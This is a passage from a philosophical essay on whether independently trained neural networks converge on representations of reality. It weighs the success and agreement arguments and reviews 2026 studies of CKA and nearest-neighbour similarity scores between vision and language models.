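A sequel, *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), argues for the weaker conclusion that successful systems contain "quasi-representations", internal states that would count as representations if they were about anything. Its example is GraphCast, Google DeepMind's model for global weather forecasts up to ten days ahead. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues trained it directly on reanalysis data, which are reconstructions of past weather (*Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting*, 2023). If a state inside GraphCast rose and fell with the strength of the jet stream, and the forecast depended on that state, it would presumably be a quasi-representation whether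 or not it was about the jet stream.

The weaker version, which posits only quasi-representations, avoids a difficulty. The 2024 argument held that accuracy would explain AlphaFold2's success even if the trained system had popped into existence on DeepMind's servers. Yet on some naturalistic theories, a state is about something only because of its history. On those theories, an AlphaFold2 with no history would predict just as well while representing nothing, so success would not be evidence that a system's states are about anything. However, as *Explaining AI's successes* emphasizes, an anti-realist can accept quasi-representations too, so they do little to support the conclusion that a feature corresponds to real structure.

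Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply the no-miracles argument twice, first to a network and then to a person's explanation of that network. In the first step, they treat a network that handles new inputs well as the theory. They argue that its success would be miraculous if its representations and computations did not roughly match the entities and laws in the training data. They add in a parenthesis that the match must then extend to the natural world, and most of the dispute over recurrence is about this added claim.

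In the second step, a researcher's explanation of the network correctly predicts the activity at every layer, and this activity meets Harding's three conditions for representing a property. This success would be a coincidence unless the explanation roughly matched how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's best example is a small network that does modular arithmetic, the kind of addition we do on a clock face. They admit that other published explanations match their networks less closely. This step is better supported than the first, because researchers can inspect every layer and intervene on it. But its conclusion is about the network, so a perfect explanation of a network that recognizes photographs by their watermarks would only show how the network detects watermarks.

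### Training data as accommodated facts

Worrall gives a theory no credit for the type of result that was used to build it. By the same standard, a network gets no credit for fitting its training data. Large networks can even memorize random labels, which have no relation to the inputs.

The usual reply is that researchers test networks on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. This answers the charge of memorization well, but it is less clear that it satisfies Worrall, since a held-out photograph is a new instance of a familiar type. AlphaFold2 had trained on a large database of known protein structures before it was tested on new proteins in CASP. Predicting their structures was roughly like using Kepler's ellipse to predict a new position of Mars. Success in either case is good evidence that the regularity extends beyond the cases used to find it. But a watermark that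 appears throughout a collection of photographs also appears in the held-out ones, so a network that relies on it will pass the test.

Success on a new kind of input, or at a task nobody trained the network for, is better evidence. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (Cao and Yamins, 2021) discusses perhaps the closest parallel to Fresnel's white spot. Researchers trained networks to name the objects in photographs, without using brain recordings. The networks' inner layers then predicted neural responses to images in several areas of a monkey's visual cortex at least as well as models fitted to neural data did. Untrained networks did worse, and so did layers that corresponded to the wrong brain area. Cao and Yamins compare the result to the way the speed of light "just falls out" of Maxwell's equations.

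The match between the network and the visual cortex is a striking success, and the network was not trained to produce it. But it directly supports only the claim that the two process images in similar ways. The further conclusion that both have found structure in the world depends on why two such different systems came to agree, rather than on one network's success.

### Why agreement is a separate argument

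A model's success and its agreement with other models can each occur without the other. A Mercator map and a map centered on the North Pole can both be accurate, yet they space cities very differently. Conversely, two astronomers who fit epicycles to the same observations will draw nearly the same circles, but their agreement is not evidence that planets move on epicycles.

We need to separate the success argument from the agreement argument. The first is that a model predicts so well that it must be roughly accurate. The second is that several models reached the same result separately, so something must have caused them all to reach it. Unlike the success argument, the agreement argument needs at least two models, but they don't have to predict well.

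The classic agreement argument is Jean Perrin's case for atoms. Perrin estimated Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance, from the way tiny grains of resin settle at different heights in water, and again from how far the grains wander as they jitter. Other physicists had derived it from the blue of the sky, the spectrum of hot bodies and the helium that radium gives off. In 1913 Perrin listed more than a dozen such estimates, nearly all between 6 × 10²³ and 7.5 × 10²³. Without molecules, there is no reason for the color of the sky and the decay of radium to yield the same number. And a mistake about water's viscosity would spoil the estimate from jittering grains without affecting the one from radium.

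Writers on neural networks often move between the two arguments without saying so. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest in a footnote that the NMA could explain the PRH, because networks converge to the true structure of the process that generated the data as they become better predictors. But the NMA shows at most that each good network is accurate. For good networks to converge, there must also be only one accurate way to represent the data, or very few, and the success of individual networks does not show that. Huh and colleagues also compare the PRH to convergent realism, whose main evidence is the success of science, although their own evidence is agreement between models.

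The PRH's step from similar representations to a shared reality is an agreement argument. Its strength depends on how independent the models are.

### Five models and one dataset

Suppose researchers find the same feature in five models. Let each model have a 0.9 chance of forming the feature if it reflects structure in the world, and a 0.3 chance if it does not. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the finding favors world structure. It is the probability of the finding if the feature reflects such structure, divided by the probability if it does not.

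If the models are independent, the probabilities multiply:

$$\frac{0.9^5}{0.3^5} = 3^5 = 243.$$

Suppose instead that all five models trained on one dataset, which determines whether they form the feature, so either all of them have it or none do. Once we have examined one model, the others add no evidence, and the ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3. Finally, suppose the shared data would produce the feature with probability 0.9 whether or not the feature reflects anything beyond the dataset. The ratio is then 0.9/0.9 = 1, so the agreement is no evidence that the feature reflects world structure. For someone who starts out 10% confident that it does, the three cases give the following results.

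| How the five models relate | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| They are independent | 243 | 96% |
| One dataset settles the matter for all five | 3 | 25% |
| The shared data would give the feature 90% of the time anyway | 1 | 10% |

Real cases are messier, since networks trained on the same data from different seeds do differ somewhat. Suppose that, if the feature does not reflect world structure, there is still a 1 in 4 chance that the dataset contains a quirk that imitates it. With the quirk, each model separately has a 0.9 chance of forming the feature, and without it a 0.1 chance. A single model still has a 0.3 chance overall, as before. But the chance that all five form the feature is now

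$$0.25 \times 0.9^5 + 0.75 \times 0.1^5 \approx 0.148,$$

and the ratio is 0.590/0.148, or about 4. Training more models on the same data hardly helps. Even with a thousand of them the ratio could not exceed 4, because there was a 1 in 4 chance of a quirk that would affect them all. Five more models trained on a second dataset, with its own separate 1 in 4 chance of the quirk, would raise the ratio to about 16. What matters most is the number of independent datasets, and the same reasoning applies to anything else the models share, such as an architecture.

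Philosophers of science study this problem in work on robustness analysis, which concerns when agreement among imperfect models is evidence. The biologist Richard Levins was optimistic, writing in 1966 that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that models can agree because they share a false assumption. Climate models are a well-studied case, since different laboratories often share code and check their models against the same observations. Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011 that 24 leading climate models carried about as much information as eight independent ones. The philosopher Wendy Parker argued the same year that agreement among such models does not generally justify much more confidence in their predictions.

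AI weather models provide an example closer to the PRH. Preliminary workshop slides posted by ECMWF, Europe's center for medium-range weather forecasting, compare GraphCast with Microsoft's Aurora. They score how closely two models match in which inputs they represent as similar, with a maximum of 1. Different versions of GraphCast score about 0.95 with each other, while GraphCast and Aurora score from about 0.5 in the wintry mid-latitudes to 0.8 in the tropics. The slides tentatively conclude that such models "seem to share the same underlying description of reality".

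The weather networks also share a dataset, a reanalysis called ERA5. RealClimate, a blog run by climate scientists, attributes the recent progress in AI weather forecasting, including GraphCast, to training on ERA5, and Aurora's larger training set includes it too. ECMWF makes ERA5 by combining weather observations with its own physical model, which fills in the places and times that nobody measured. So the networks may agree because of how the atmosphere works, or because they have all learned the biases of ECMWF's model. Training networks on another center's reanalysis, made with a different physical model, would help distinguish these explanations.

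These networks cannot be completely independent, because their training data all come from the same planet. In 2018 Jonah Schupbach proposed a more usable standard, under which a new result adds support for a hypothesis if it rules out a rival explanation of the earlier results. When Robert Brown saw particles from pollen jiggling in water in 1827, one explanation was that they were alive. He ruled this out by finding that powdered glass and rock jiggle too. Watching a thousand more pollen grains would not have ruled it out. Retraining a network from a new seed is like watching more pollen. It can show that a feature is not an accident of the starting weights, but it does not rule out any explanation based on data, architecture or objective.

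### Hard tasks and few solutions

Cao and Yamins offer a reason to expect agreement even between systems with little common history, which they call the contravariance principle. The harder a task is, the fewer solutions it has, so two systems that both solve a hard task are more likely to resemble each other. For example, almost any network can tell two simple shapes apart on a gray background, but far fewer can sort ordinary photographs into a thousand categories. The first reason Huh and colleagues give for the PRH is much the same idea, that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few.

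Cao and Yamins define one task as harder than another if everything that solves the first also solves the second, so the harder task cannot have more solutions. They acknowledge that this makes the principle a tautology. But fewer solutions are not necessarily more alike. Suppose an easy task accepts any whole number from −10 to 10, and a harder one accepts only −10 and 10. The harder task has 2 solutions instead of 21, but they are as far apart as any two in the original set. Cao and Yamins do not claim that hard tasks have unique solutions. They say that networks should resemble brains only if the good solutions lie close together, which we have to find out by experiment.

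The monkey recordings are Cao and Yamins's main evidence that vision is such a task. They stress that the networks that best predicted the neurons' responses came from engineers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew hardly any neuroscience. These networks are more independent of a monkey's visual system than two networks trained on the same photographs are of each other, since ImageNet did not shape the monkey's visual system. But the independence is incomplete because, as Cao and Yamins mention, the engineers' designs descended from earlier ones that neuroscience had inspired.

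Newer results make the case look weaker. Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026), in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, report that networks with very different architectures and training now match neural recordings about equally well, especially when researchers allow a flexible mapping from network to brain. That could mean that the networks have all found the same solution, or that the comparison is too loose to tell them apart. They also point out that better performance does not always make a network more brainlike, and that most classically trained vision networks rely on texture where people rely on shape. If harder tasks limited the good solutions to a small set of similar ones, we would expect better networks to be more brainlike.

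Bosch and colleagues propose a different explanation for agreement. An animal's Umwelt is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. On their view, a network has an Umwelt too, determined by its data, architecture and objective. Two systems share representations where these constraints overlap, and differences elsewhere are useful specializations rather than failures to reach a common ideal. A bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that people cannot see, and a bigger brain would not give it human vision.

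Some of their evidence does not count against the PRH, since Huh and colleagues already concede that systems with fundamentally different information will differ. The texture example is stronger evidence against it, because people and networks can look at the same photographs. The proposal's own weakness is that one can always explain agreement afterwards by some overlap in constraints, and disagreement by some difference. To test it, researchers would have to say in advance which constraints matter for which features.

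The two views are also closer than they seem. Bosch and colleagues accept that some features may be common to all animals. Sight, touch and echolocation can all reveal a solid object that blocks the way. An animal needs to know about such objects both because of what it does and because they are there. If a task forces every solver to represent something, both the task and the world help cause that representation. So the task-difficulty argument can explain why a feature recurs among systems that face the same task, but it gives no reason to expect the feature in systems that do something else.

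### What a shared structure is about

Even if some recurring structure does have a common cause in the world, we still need to explain what the structure represents. Ramidi and Scharp (2026) argue in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* that the meaning must lie in the relations among a model's vectors, because retraining the model changes the vectors but hardly changes the relations, as with the two toy networks. They accept that models of text, images and sound share a relational structure, but reject the conclusion that it belongs to a fundamental level of reality. It might instead come from the algorithms, from the way human brains process information, or from the conditions of human life on Earth, which shape all our data.

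This resembles structural realism, and the disagreements among structuralists carry over to networks. Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, distinguishes four positions. A structural realist would say that networks discover structure that exists independently in nature, while a structural idealist would say that architecture and training impose it. An eliminative structuralist would say that a feature is only its place in a web of relations. A non-eliminative structuralist would say that features exist in their own right but are defined by their position in the structure. Culcu classified five machine learning papers, three as structural idealist and none as structural realist. This is weak evidence of what researchers in general believe, because there were only five papers, none was about convergence, and one person did the coding.

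Newman's objection to purely relational accounts is that some relation or other will always fit. It has less force between two networks, because the relations are already given by the distances between the vectors. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and colleagues, who matched images to words using only the distances within a vision model and within a language model, with no paired examples. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, the resulting classifier was right 51.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. That could not happen if any structure fitted any other equally well. The objection applies again when one of the two structures is the world itself, because someone then has to specify which relations in the world the distances should match.

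Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that similarity between networks cannot settle what they represent. They rely on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem. Suppose a state in a network occurs whenever the input shows a dog, and also when it shows a horse in bad light. We would like to say that the state represents dogs and is sometimes mistaken. But its activity fits equally well with the claim that it represents dogs-or-badly-lit-horses and is never mistaken. It also fits with the claim that the state represents a pattern of reflected light, which comes earlier in the same causal chain. Comparing kernels does not help, because a second network with the same kernel has the same ambiguity.

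A popular solution ties content to function. According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it has that function because tracking that thing helped the system, or its ancestors, succeed. Nicholas Shea extends this to functions that a system acquires by learning, which would let trained networks qualify. What a state represents then depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. For example, two networks might have identical kernels at some layer, including the same dog direction. The first network's later layers might use that direction to name the breed, while the second's ignore it. A similarity score would not reflect this difference, but on a functional theory only the first network represents dogs. Landau and Keren conclude that the PRH needs an analysis tied to particular tasks, and they look to mechanistic interpretability to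 supply it.

Landau and Keren also cite *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, in which Gröger and colleagues (2026) found that most of the evidence for similarity in overall geometry disappears after a correction for the size of the networks, while agreement about close neighbors remains. Landau and Keren treat this as a practical consequence of the disjunction problem, but the two problems are different. The correction concerns whether the similarity is real, whereas the disjunction problem would arise even if two networks matched perfectly.

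The objection works against the claim that convergence shows that networks represent reality. It weakens the agreement argument less, because that argument needs a common cause but no theory of content. Perrin's grains of resin were evidence of molecules without representing them. Agreement between sufficiently different systems can also reduce the ambiguity. If five networks all respond to dogs, but each also mistakenly responds to something different, dogs are the only thing they all respond to. If a language model shares the relevant structure with a vision model, the structure can't just be a pattern of reflected light, because the language model receives no light. The ambiguity is worst for the least independent models, because models that share training data are likely to respond to the same wrong things too.

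Coelho Mollo and Millière argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that text reflects the world because people who live in the world wrote it, and that this gives language models an indirect causal link to the things words are about. Further training for accuracy and helpfulness can then give the models' internal states a function. If this is right, a language model's states can be about dogs. But every such link passes through human writers, so two language models trained on the same writers don't provide independent evidence about the world.

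Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, argues that accurate prediction does not make a general-purpose network a scientific representation, because its users only run the calculation and have no agreed way to interpret its parts as representing parts of the system they are studying. Kieval thinks a network can qualify if its designers build in theoretical knowledge of the subject, as AlphaFold2's designers did with the geometry of physical structures. This built-in theory gives scientists a reason to trust what a single network has learned. But it also makes agreement among networks that share it less surprising, and so weaker evidence that each found the structure in its data.

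## Similarity scores between whole representations

The agreement argument depends on evidence that separately trained networks represent things similarly. The easiest way to get it is to download models that other people have trained, run the same inputs through them and compute a similarity score. Most of the evidence for and against the PRH comes from comparisons like this. Four groups re-examined that evidence in 2026. They used many of the same models but reached different conclusions, mainly because they measured different kinds of similarity.

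### Two scores that can disagree

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models' kernels, the tables of inner products between inputs. Before computing the kernels, we subtract each model's average vector from all of its vectors. If K̄ and L̄ are the resulting tables, then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}\,\bar L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\bar L_{ij}^2}}.$$

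The score runs from 0 to 1, and it does not change if we rotate a representation or scale it uniformly. The two toy networks that differ by a rotation therefore have a CKA of 1. Either of them has a CKA of about 0.80 with the third toy network, which encodes the car ten times as strongly.

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap (mKNN) ignores the size of the distances. For each input i, we list the k inputs closest to it in model A and the k closest to it in model B, and find what share of the two lists is the same. The score is the average over all n inputs:

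$$\mathrm{mKNN} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}.$$

Suppose three models each have a layer with a single neuron, which responds to six photographs as follows.

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spaniel | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hound | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Hatchback | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Sedan | 21 | 23 | 21 |
| Van | 23 | 21 | 200 |

With one neuron per layer, CKA is the squared correlation between two columns. Models A and B both put the dogs far from the cars, which accounts for nearly all of the variation, so their CKA is 0.97. But every photograph has a different nearest neighbor in A than in B, so mKNN with k = 1 is 0. The terrier's nearest neighbor, for example, is the spaniel in A and the hound in B. With k = 2, mKNN is 1, because in both models each dog's two nearest neighbors are the other two dogs, and each car's are the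 other two cars.

Models A and C show the opposite pattern. Every photograph has the same nearest neighbor in both, so mKNN is 1 at k = 1. But C puts the van far from everything else, and CKA is only 0.38.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with vision models of several sizes. Some of the vision models were trained to classify images, some to fill in hidden parts of images, and some (CLIP) to match images with captions. Others (DINOv2) were trained on images without labels. The inputs were 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions from the WIT dataset. The researchers computed mKNN with k = 10 between every layer of a language model and every layer of a vision model, and used the highest value as the score for that pair of models.

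Language models that were better at predicting ordinary web text matched the vision models more closely, in a roughly linear relationship. Better vision models also matched the language models more closely. CLIP scored highest, as expected from its training, and its score fell after further training to classify images. The scores only reached about 0.16, which means that on average 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbors were also among the ten nearest neighbors of its caption. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this is strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

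"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also compared 78 vision models with one another on 1,000 photographs of places, after grouping the models by how many of 19 classification tasks each could solve. The most competent models were more alike than the weakest ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but the weak models may also have been less alike partly because their training data were less alike. Of the 78 models, 49 were small networks of one design, each trained on a different dataset, and many of those datasets were synthetic. A network that has seen only artificial patterns will probably do badly on photographs and also differ from the other networks.

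The choice of score matters too. Huh and colleagues began with CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind of data. They switched to mKNN because CKA also counts the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. The reason is sensible, but they chose the score after seeing some results. They did publish results for several other scores, and the trend became clearer as they restricted the comparison to closer neighbors.

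### Chance agreement in wide and deep models

It is hard to interpret a score of 0.16 without knowing what two unrelated models would get. For mKNN this null baseline is easy to derive. Each input has n − 1 possible neighbors, and model B picks k of them. If the models are unrelated, any one of model A's neighbors is also one of model B's with probability k/(n − 1). The expected overlap is therefore

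$$\frac{k}{n-1} = \frac{10}{1023} \approx 0.0098,$$

so 0.16 is about sixteen times what chance would give. The baseline depends only on k and n, which means it is the same for every pair of models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, by Gröger and colleagues, shows that the baseline for CKA grows with the width of the layers, d, divided by the number of inputs, n. The numerator of CKA can be written as the sum of the squared covariances between each neuron in one model and each neuron in the other. Suppose all the neurons vary independently with variance 1. Each true covariance is then 0, but in a sample of n inputs its square averages 1/(n − 1). There are d² pairs of neurons, so the numerator averages d²/(n − 1). The denominator is about d when there are many more inputs than neurons, so the baseline is about d/n. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers of 100 neurons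 would score about 0.1.

The baseline approaches 1 when layers have far more independent neurons than there are inputs, because almost any two inputs are then nearly perpendicular. The kernels of any two such layers are similar because both have large values on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere. In Huh and colleagues' comparisons, d/n ranged from 0.19 to 8. A larger model can therefore get a higher CKA than a smaller one without resembling the vision model any more closely.

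Depth also inflates the scores. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers to search, and two with 40 layers each have 1,600. The highest of 1,600 noisy scores will usually be higher than the highest of 144. When Gröger and colleagues simulated unrelated models with random layers, the highest CKA rose as they increased the number of layers from 2 to 128.

Their correction is to shuffle the captions, so that the images no longer have the right ones. They recompute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, exactly as before. After doing this many times, they find a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled results exceed. If T is the score with the real captions, the calibrated score is

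$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right).$$

For example, a raw score of 0.50 with a threshold of 0.40 becomes 0.10/0.60, or about 0.17. A perfect score stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original experiment with 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation for mKNN stayed near 0.85. They found the same contrast between CKA and mKNN when comparing captions with videos, provided the video models were large enough.

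They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the PRH, because models with the same kernel must have the same neighbors, while A and C have the same neighbors but different kernels. They also tried a version of CKA that gives weight only to inputs very close together, and found no agreement between models after calibration. So even when models give an input the same neighbors, they seem to place those neighbors at different distances.

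### Larger collections and finer distinctions

Ten neighbors out of 1,024 is about 1% of the collection, so the comparison may not be very local. If a small collection has only one other picture of a sports car, that picture will be a sports car's nearest neighbor in almost any sensible representation. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, argue that much of the agreement in the original experiment came from this lack of alternatives. In a larger collection, the nearest neighbor might be another car at the same angle in a vision model, but a caption about the same make of car in a language model.

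To test this, they kept the same 1,024 queries but searched for neighbors in collections of up to 15 million image–caption pairs. For DINOv2 and a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. These scores are still thousands of times higher than chance, because the chance score also shrinks as the collection grows. But two identical representations would score 1 in a collection of any size, so two representations can score far above chance and still be far from identical.

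Pairs of models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, which suggests that the drop doesn't just reflect nearest neighbors becoming unreliable at that size. One of these pairs was OpenLLaMA at two sizes, and those models are hardly independent. Another was DINOv2 and CLIP's vision encoder, which differ more in their training.

When Koepke and colleagues kept k at 1% of the collection as it grew, the score between vision and language models stayed stable. The trend with capability also depended on k. Among a million pairs, better language models were closer to DINOv2 with k = 10,000 but not with k = 10. The trend that supports the PRH is therefore a trend in coarse agreement. This also changes the meaning of the Aristotelian hypothesis, because the "local" neighborhoods that survived calibration were about 1% of the collection.

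They also checked whether the trend continues in newer models, using 55 language models and the original 1,024 captions. They fitted a line to the older models and used it to predict the newer models' scores. When they measured ability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line's predictions were worse than guessing the newer models' average score. When they used the two measures closest to predicting ordinary text, its predictions were better than that guess and accounted for 30% and 49% of the variation. So whether the trend has stopped depends partly on how ability is measured.

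The trend may also depend on the captions. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that it does continue in newer models when the captions are clean and informative enough. A short Wikipedia caption leaves out most of what is in the picture, and a better language model cannot recover the missing information. The same study finds that separately trained vision and language models can match each other better than the two halves of models trained to align images with text, but still much less than two vision models or two language models match each other.

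Better captions do not close that gap. Koepke and colleagues used Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for ImageNet photographs, and agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at between 100 and 250 words. They measured agreement with CKA and representational similarity analysis (RSA), which checks whether two models rank all pairs of inputs by distance in the same order. CKA between vision and language models reached 83–92% of its value between two vision models, but RSA reached only 51–58%. RSA was 0.75 when they kept only the three main directions of variation in each representation and 0.55 when they kept all of them, which suggests that the models agree on the broad layout but differ on the details.

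Comparisons within and between ImageNet classes don't clearly show that the disagreement is mainly about fine detail. When Koepke and colleagues compared photographs only within a single class, RSA reached 77–85% of its value between vision models. When they compared only the class averages, RSA was 0.79, or 84% of the 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. If the disagreement were mainly about fine detail, we would expect the percentage to be clearly lower within classes than between them.

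Another problem is that mKNN treats each image as having only one caption, when many captions can fit an image and vice versa. Koepke and colleagues used a dataset with 11 generated captions for each image and another with 12 generated images for each caption. As they added more captions or images, the standard scores fell, even though the models had not changed and the researchers counted any caption of the right image as a match. mKNN therefore partly measures how the dataset pairs images with text.

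### Which inputs are close, and how close

Gröger and colleagues contrasted a score for local neighbors with scores for overall geometry. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out that these scores differ in two ways. mKNN is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, they needed a global score that ignores distances.

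You et al. used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. Model A's tree, from the table above, has five links: terrier to spaniel, spaniel to hound, hound to hatchback, hatchback to sedan, and sedan to van. Their score is the share of links that two models' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths. For the same 204 pairs of models, and with the same calibration, this score rose with model size just as mKNN did. The rank correlation between the two scores across the pairs was 0.968. They conclude that convergence is not limited to local neighborhoods.

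They then made both scores sensitive to distance. After putting the two models on a common scale, they gave each shared neighbor or link a weight of

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A - \log D_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where the D's are its length in each model and τ now sets how much mismatch to tolerate. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1, 0.39 when τ is 0.1 and almost zero when τ is 0.01. The average neighbor score fell to 86%, 39% and 6% of its original value at these three settings, and the tree score fell to 83%, 35% and 5.5%.

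Some drop is inevitable, since a stricter test always gives a lower score. But the trend with model size also flattened as the test became stricter, for both neighbors and trees, and this is more informative. Larger models agree more about which inputs belong together, but their agreement about exact distances grows much less with size. You et al. found the same pattern in 143 pairs of video and text models.

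### A reply to all three studies

*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that the three studies conflict less than they seem to, because they test for agreement of different strengths. If two models agree on all distances, they must agree on the order of the distances. If they agree on the order, they must agree on every input's neighbors and on the spanning tree. None of these implications holds in reverse. The idealized models in Huh and colleagues' theory agree on all distances, whereas the evidence for the PRH came from agreement on neighbors, which is much weaker.

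They criticize the spanning trees because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbor. In model A, four of the five links are of this kind, and only the link from the hound to the hatchback connects the dogs to the cars. In 136 real pairs of vision and language models, nearest-neighbor links made up about 88% of the links that the two trees shared. So the tree score mostly repeats mKNN with k = 1, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968. In at least 93% of the pairs, the trees also shared more of the remaining links than chance would predict. But Shi and colleagues could not establish that this part of the agreement grows with model size, as global convergence would require.

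Shi and colleagues also repeated the experiment on increasingly large collections of up to 16,384 captioned photographs from the COCO dataset. Between vision and language models, the median mKNN with k = 10 fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the collection grew 64-fold. It fell much less between two vision models, and hardly at all between copies of one language model trained from different seeds. When k grew in proportion to the collection, the scores stayed nearly constant. They conclude that the drop is at least partly an effect of scale, because with k fixed, an item's nearest neighbors are closer to it in a larger collection.

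This is less of a disagreement than it sounds, because Koepke and colleagues had also said that a larger collection makes for a finer test. Models can pass the finer test, as the copies trained from different seeds do, but vision and language models mostly fail it. The effect of scale explains why the score changes with the size of the collection, but it does not remove the fine-grained disagreement.

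According to the reply to the calibration study, the null baseline for CKA depends on a layer's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activity varies substantially. Because the calibration keeps the highest score across all layers, the layers with the highest baselines set its threshold, and these may not be the layers where the models match best.

Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.20, which gives a calibrated score of 0.25. A larger model has a best score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.40, which gives 0.17. The raw score rises with size, but the calibrated score falls. However, the larger model's threshold might come from a different layer than its best score. If the threshold for its best-matching layer were 0.20, calibrating that layer alone would give 0.30/0.80, or 0.375, and the calibrated score would rise with size too.

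Shi and colleagues tested this in four families of language models. They measured each trend as a rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Language models | Trend in raw CKA | Trend after calibrating the highest score |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The trend disappeared, reversed or shrank sharply in the three families where the highest baseline grew at least as fast as the raw score. In Pythia, the raw score grew faster than the highest baseline, and the trend remained. The researchers could forecast the thresholds from each model's features separately. They used these forecasts and the raw scores to predict how calibration would order the models in 352 of 357 comparisons involving Pythia, and all 352 predictions were correct. When they fixed the layer in advance,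 at the middle or end of the model, calibrated CKA still tended to rise with model size in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

The question is still open because their own results are mixed. Calibrating each pair of layers before choosing the highest score should have avoided the problem, and they predicted that the LLaMA-1 trend would then stay positive, but it was −0.88. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA also had only three sizes each, too few for a trend in either family to be statistically significant.

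Another of their results is more worrying for the PRH. Transformers often have a few extremely large activations, which can dominate the distances between inputs. Huh and colleagues therefore cut off the largest values before comparing models. With this step, the BLOOMZ trends at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for mKNN. Without it, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Cutting off extreme values is reasonable, but in the BLOOMZ family it determined whether larger models were more or less similar to vision models, even on the score that had held up under every other correction.

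Shi and colleagues also found that the distances in two models differ mostly in their order, meaning which inputs are farther apart than which others. They tested whether the models might instead rank all the distances in the same order, with one model stretching the long distances more. This would lower CKA without changing any input's neighbors, and the models would still share a good deal of global structure. But after a straight-line fit between the two sets of distances, allowing for any such stretching explained at most about 0.1% more of the mismatch in the typical pair of models.

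### Coarse agreement and its possible causes

The best-supported agreement between vision and language models is coarse, and nearly every possible cause predicts coarse agreement. Captions usually name the main object in the picture, so a language model that groups captions by what they mention and a vision model that groups images by what they show will both put dogs with dogs and cars with cars. This could be because dogs and cars are real kinds of thing, or because the people who took the photographs and wrote the captions sort the world that way. Koepke and colleagues consider category-level agreement unsurprising, given how much internet data the models share.

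Calibration does not help to decide between these explanations. Shuffling the captions shows how much agreement would arise between unrelated representations, so it controls for one of the five candidate causes, the measuring instrument. But shuffling also breaks the link between each image and its caption. This removes all agreement that depends on what the models learned about that link, whether it came from the world or from a habit of caption writers. Shuffling also does not isolate the effect of architecture, for which the natural control is an untrained network.

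The rise in similarity scores with capability is also consistent with both the PRH and the shared-data explanation. More capable language models have usually trained on more text, so two capable models are likely to share more of their training data than two weak ones.

Agreement holds up best under the most fine-grained tests between copies of one model trained from different seeds, less well between different vision models, and worst between vision and language models. We would expect this ranking if similarity came mainly from what the models share in training, but also if all the models were representing reality, because images and captions contain different information.

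*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows how little a score reveals about its cause. A JEPA is a network that learns by predicting its own representation of one view of an input from another view. A text JEPA with only 109 million parameters, trained on the texts that accompany 940 million web images, had an alignment score with vision models of 0.184. Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model more than 600 times as large, scored 0.154, so size is evidently not the main factor here. Training on text about pictures may not explain the small model's higher score either, because the text half of CLIP learned from image captions, alongside the images themselves, and scored only 0.124. The three models differ in size, data and objective, so we cannot tell from their scores how much each of these contributed.

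## Matching individual sparse features across models

A similarity score for whole representations gives one number for a pair of models, so it doesn't show which features they share. To identify shared features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on each model and look for pairs of entries in the two SAEs' dictionaries that seem to encode the same thing. They then count the pairs or score how well the entries match. This comes closer to the test that Olah and colleagues proposed for universality, because it picks out particular features. But each SAE is a trained network with its own random initialization, so two dictionaries can differ even when the models are identical.

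### From neurons to features

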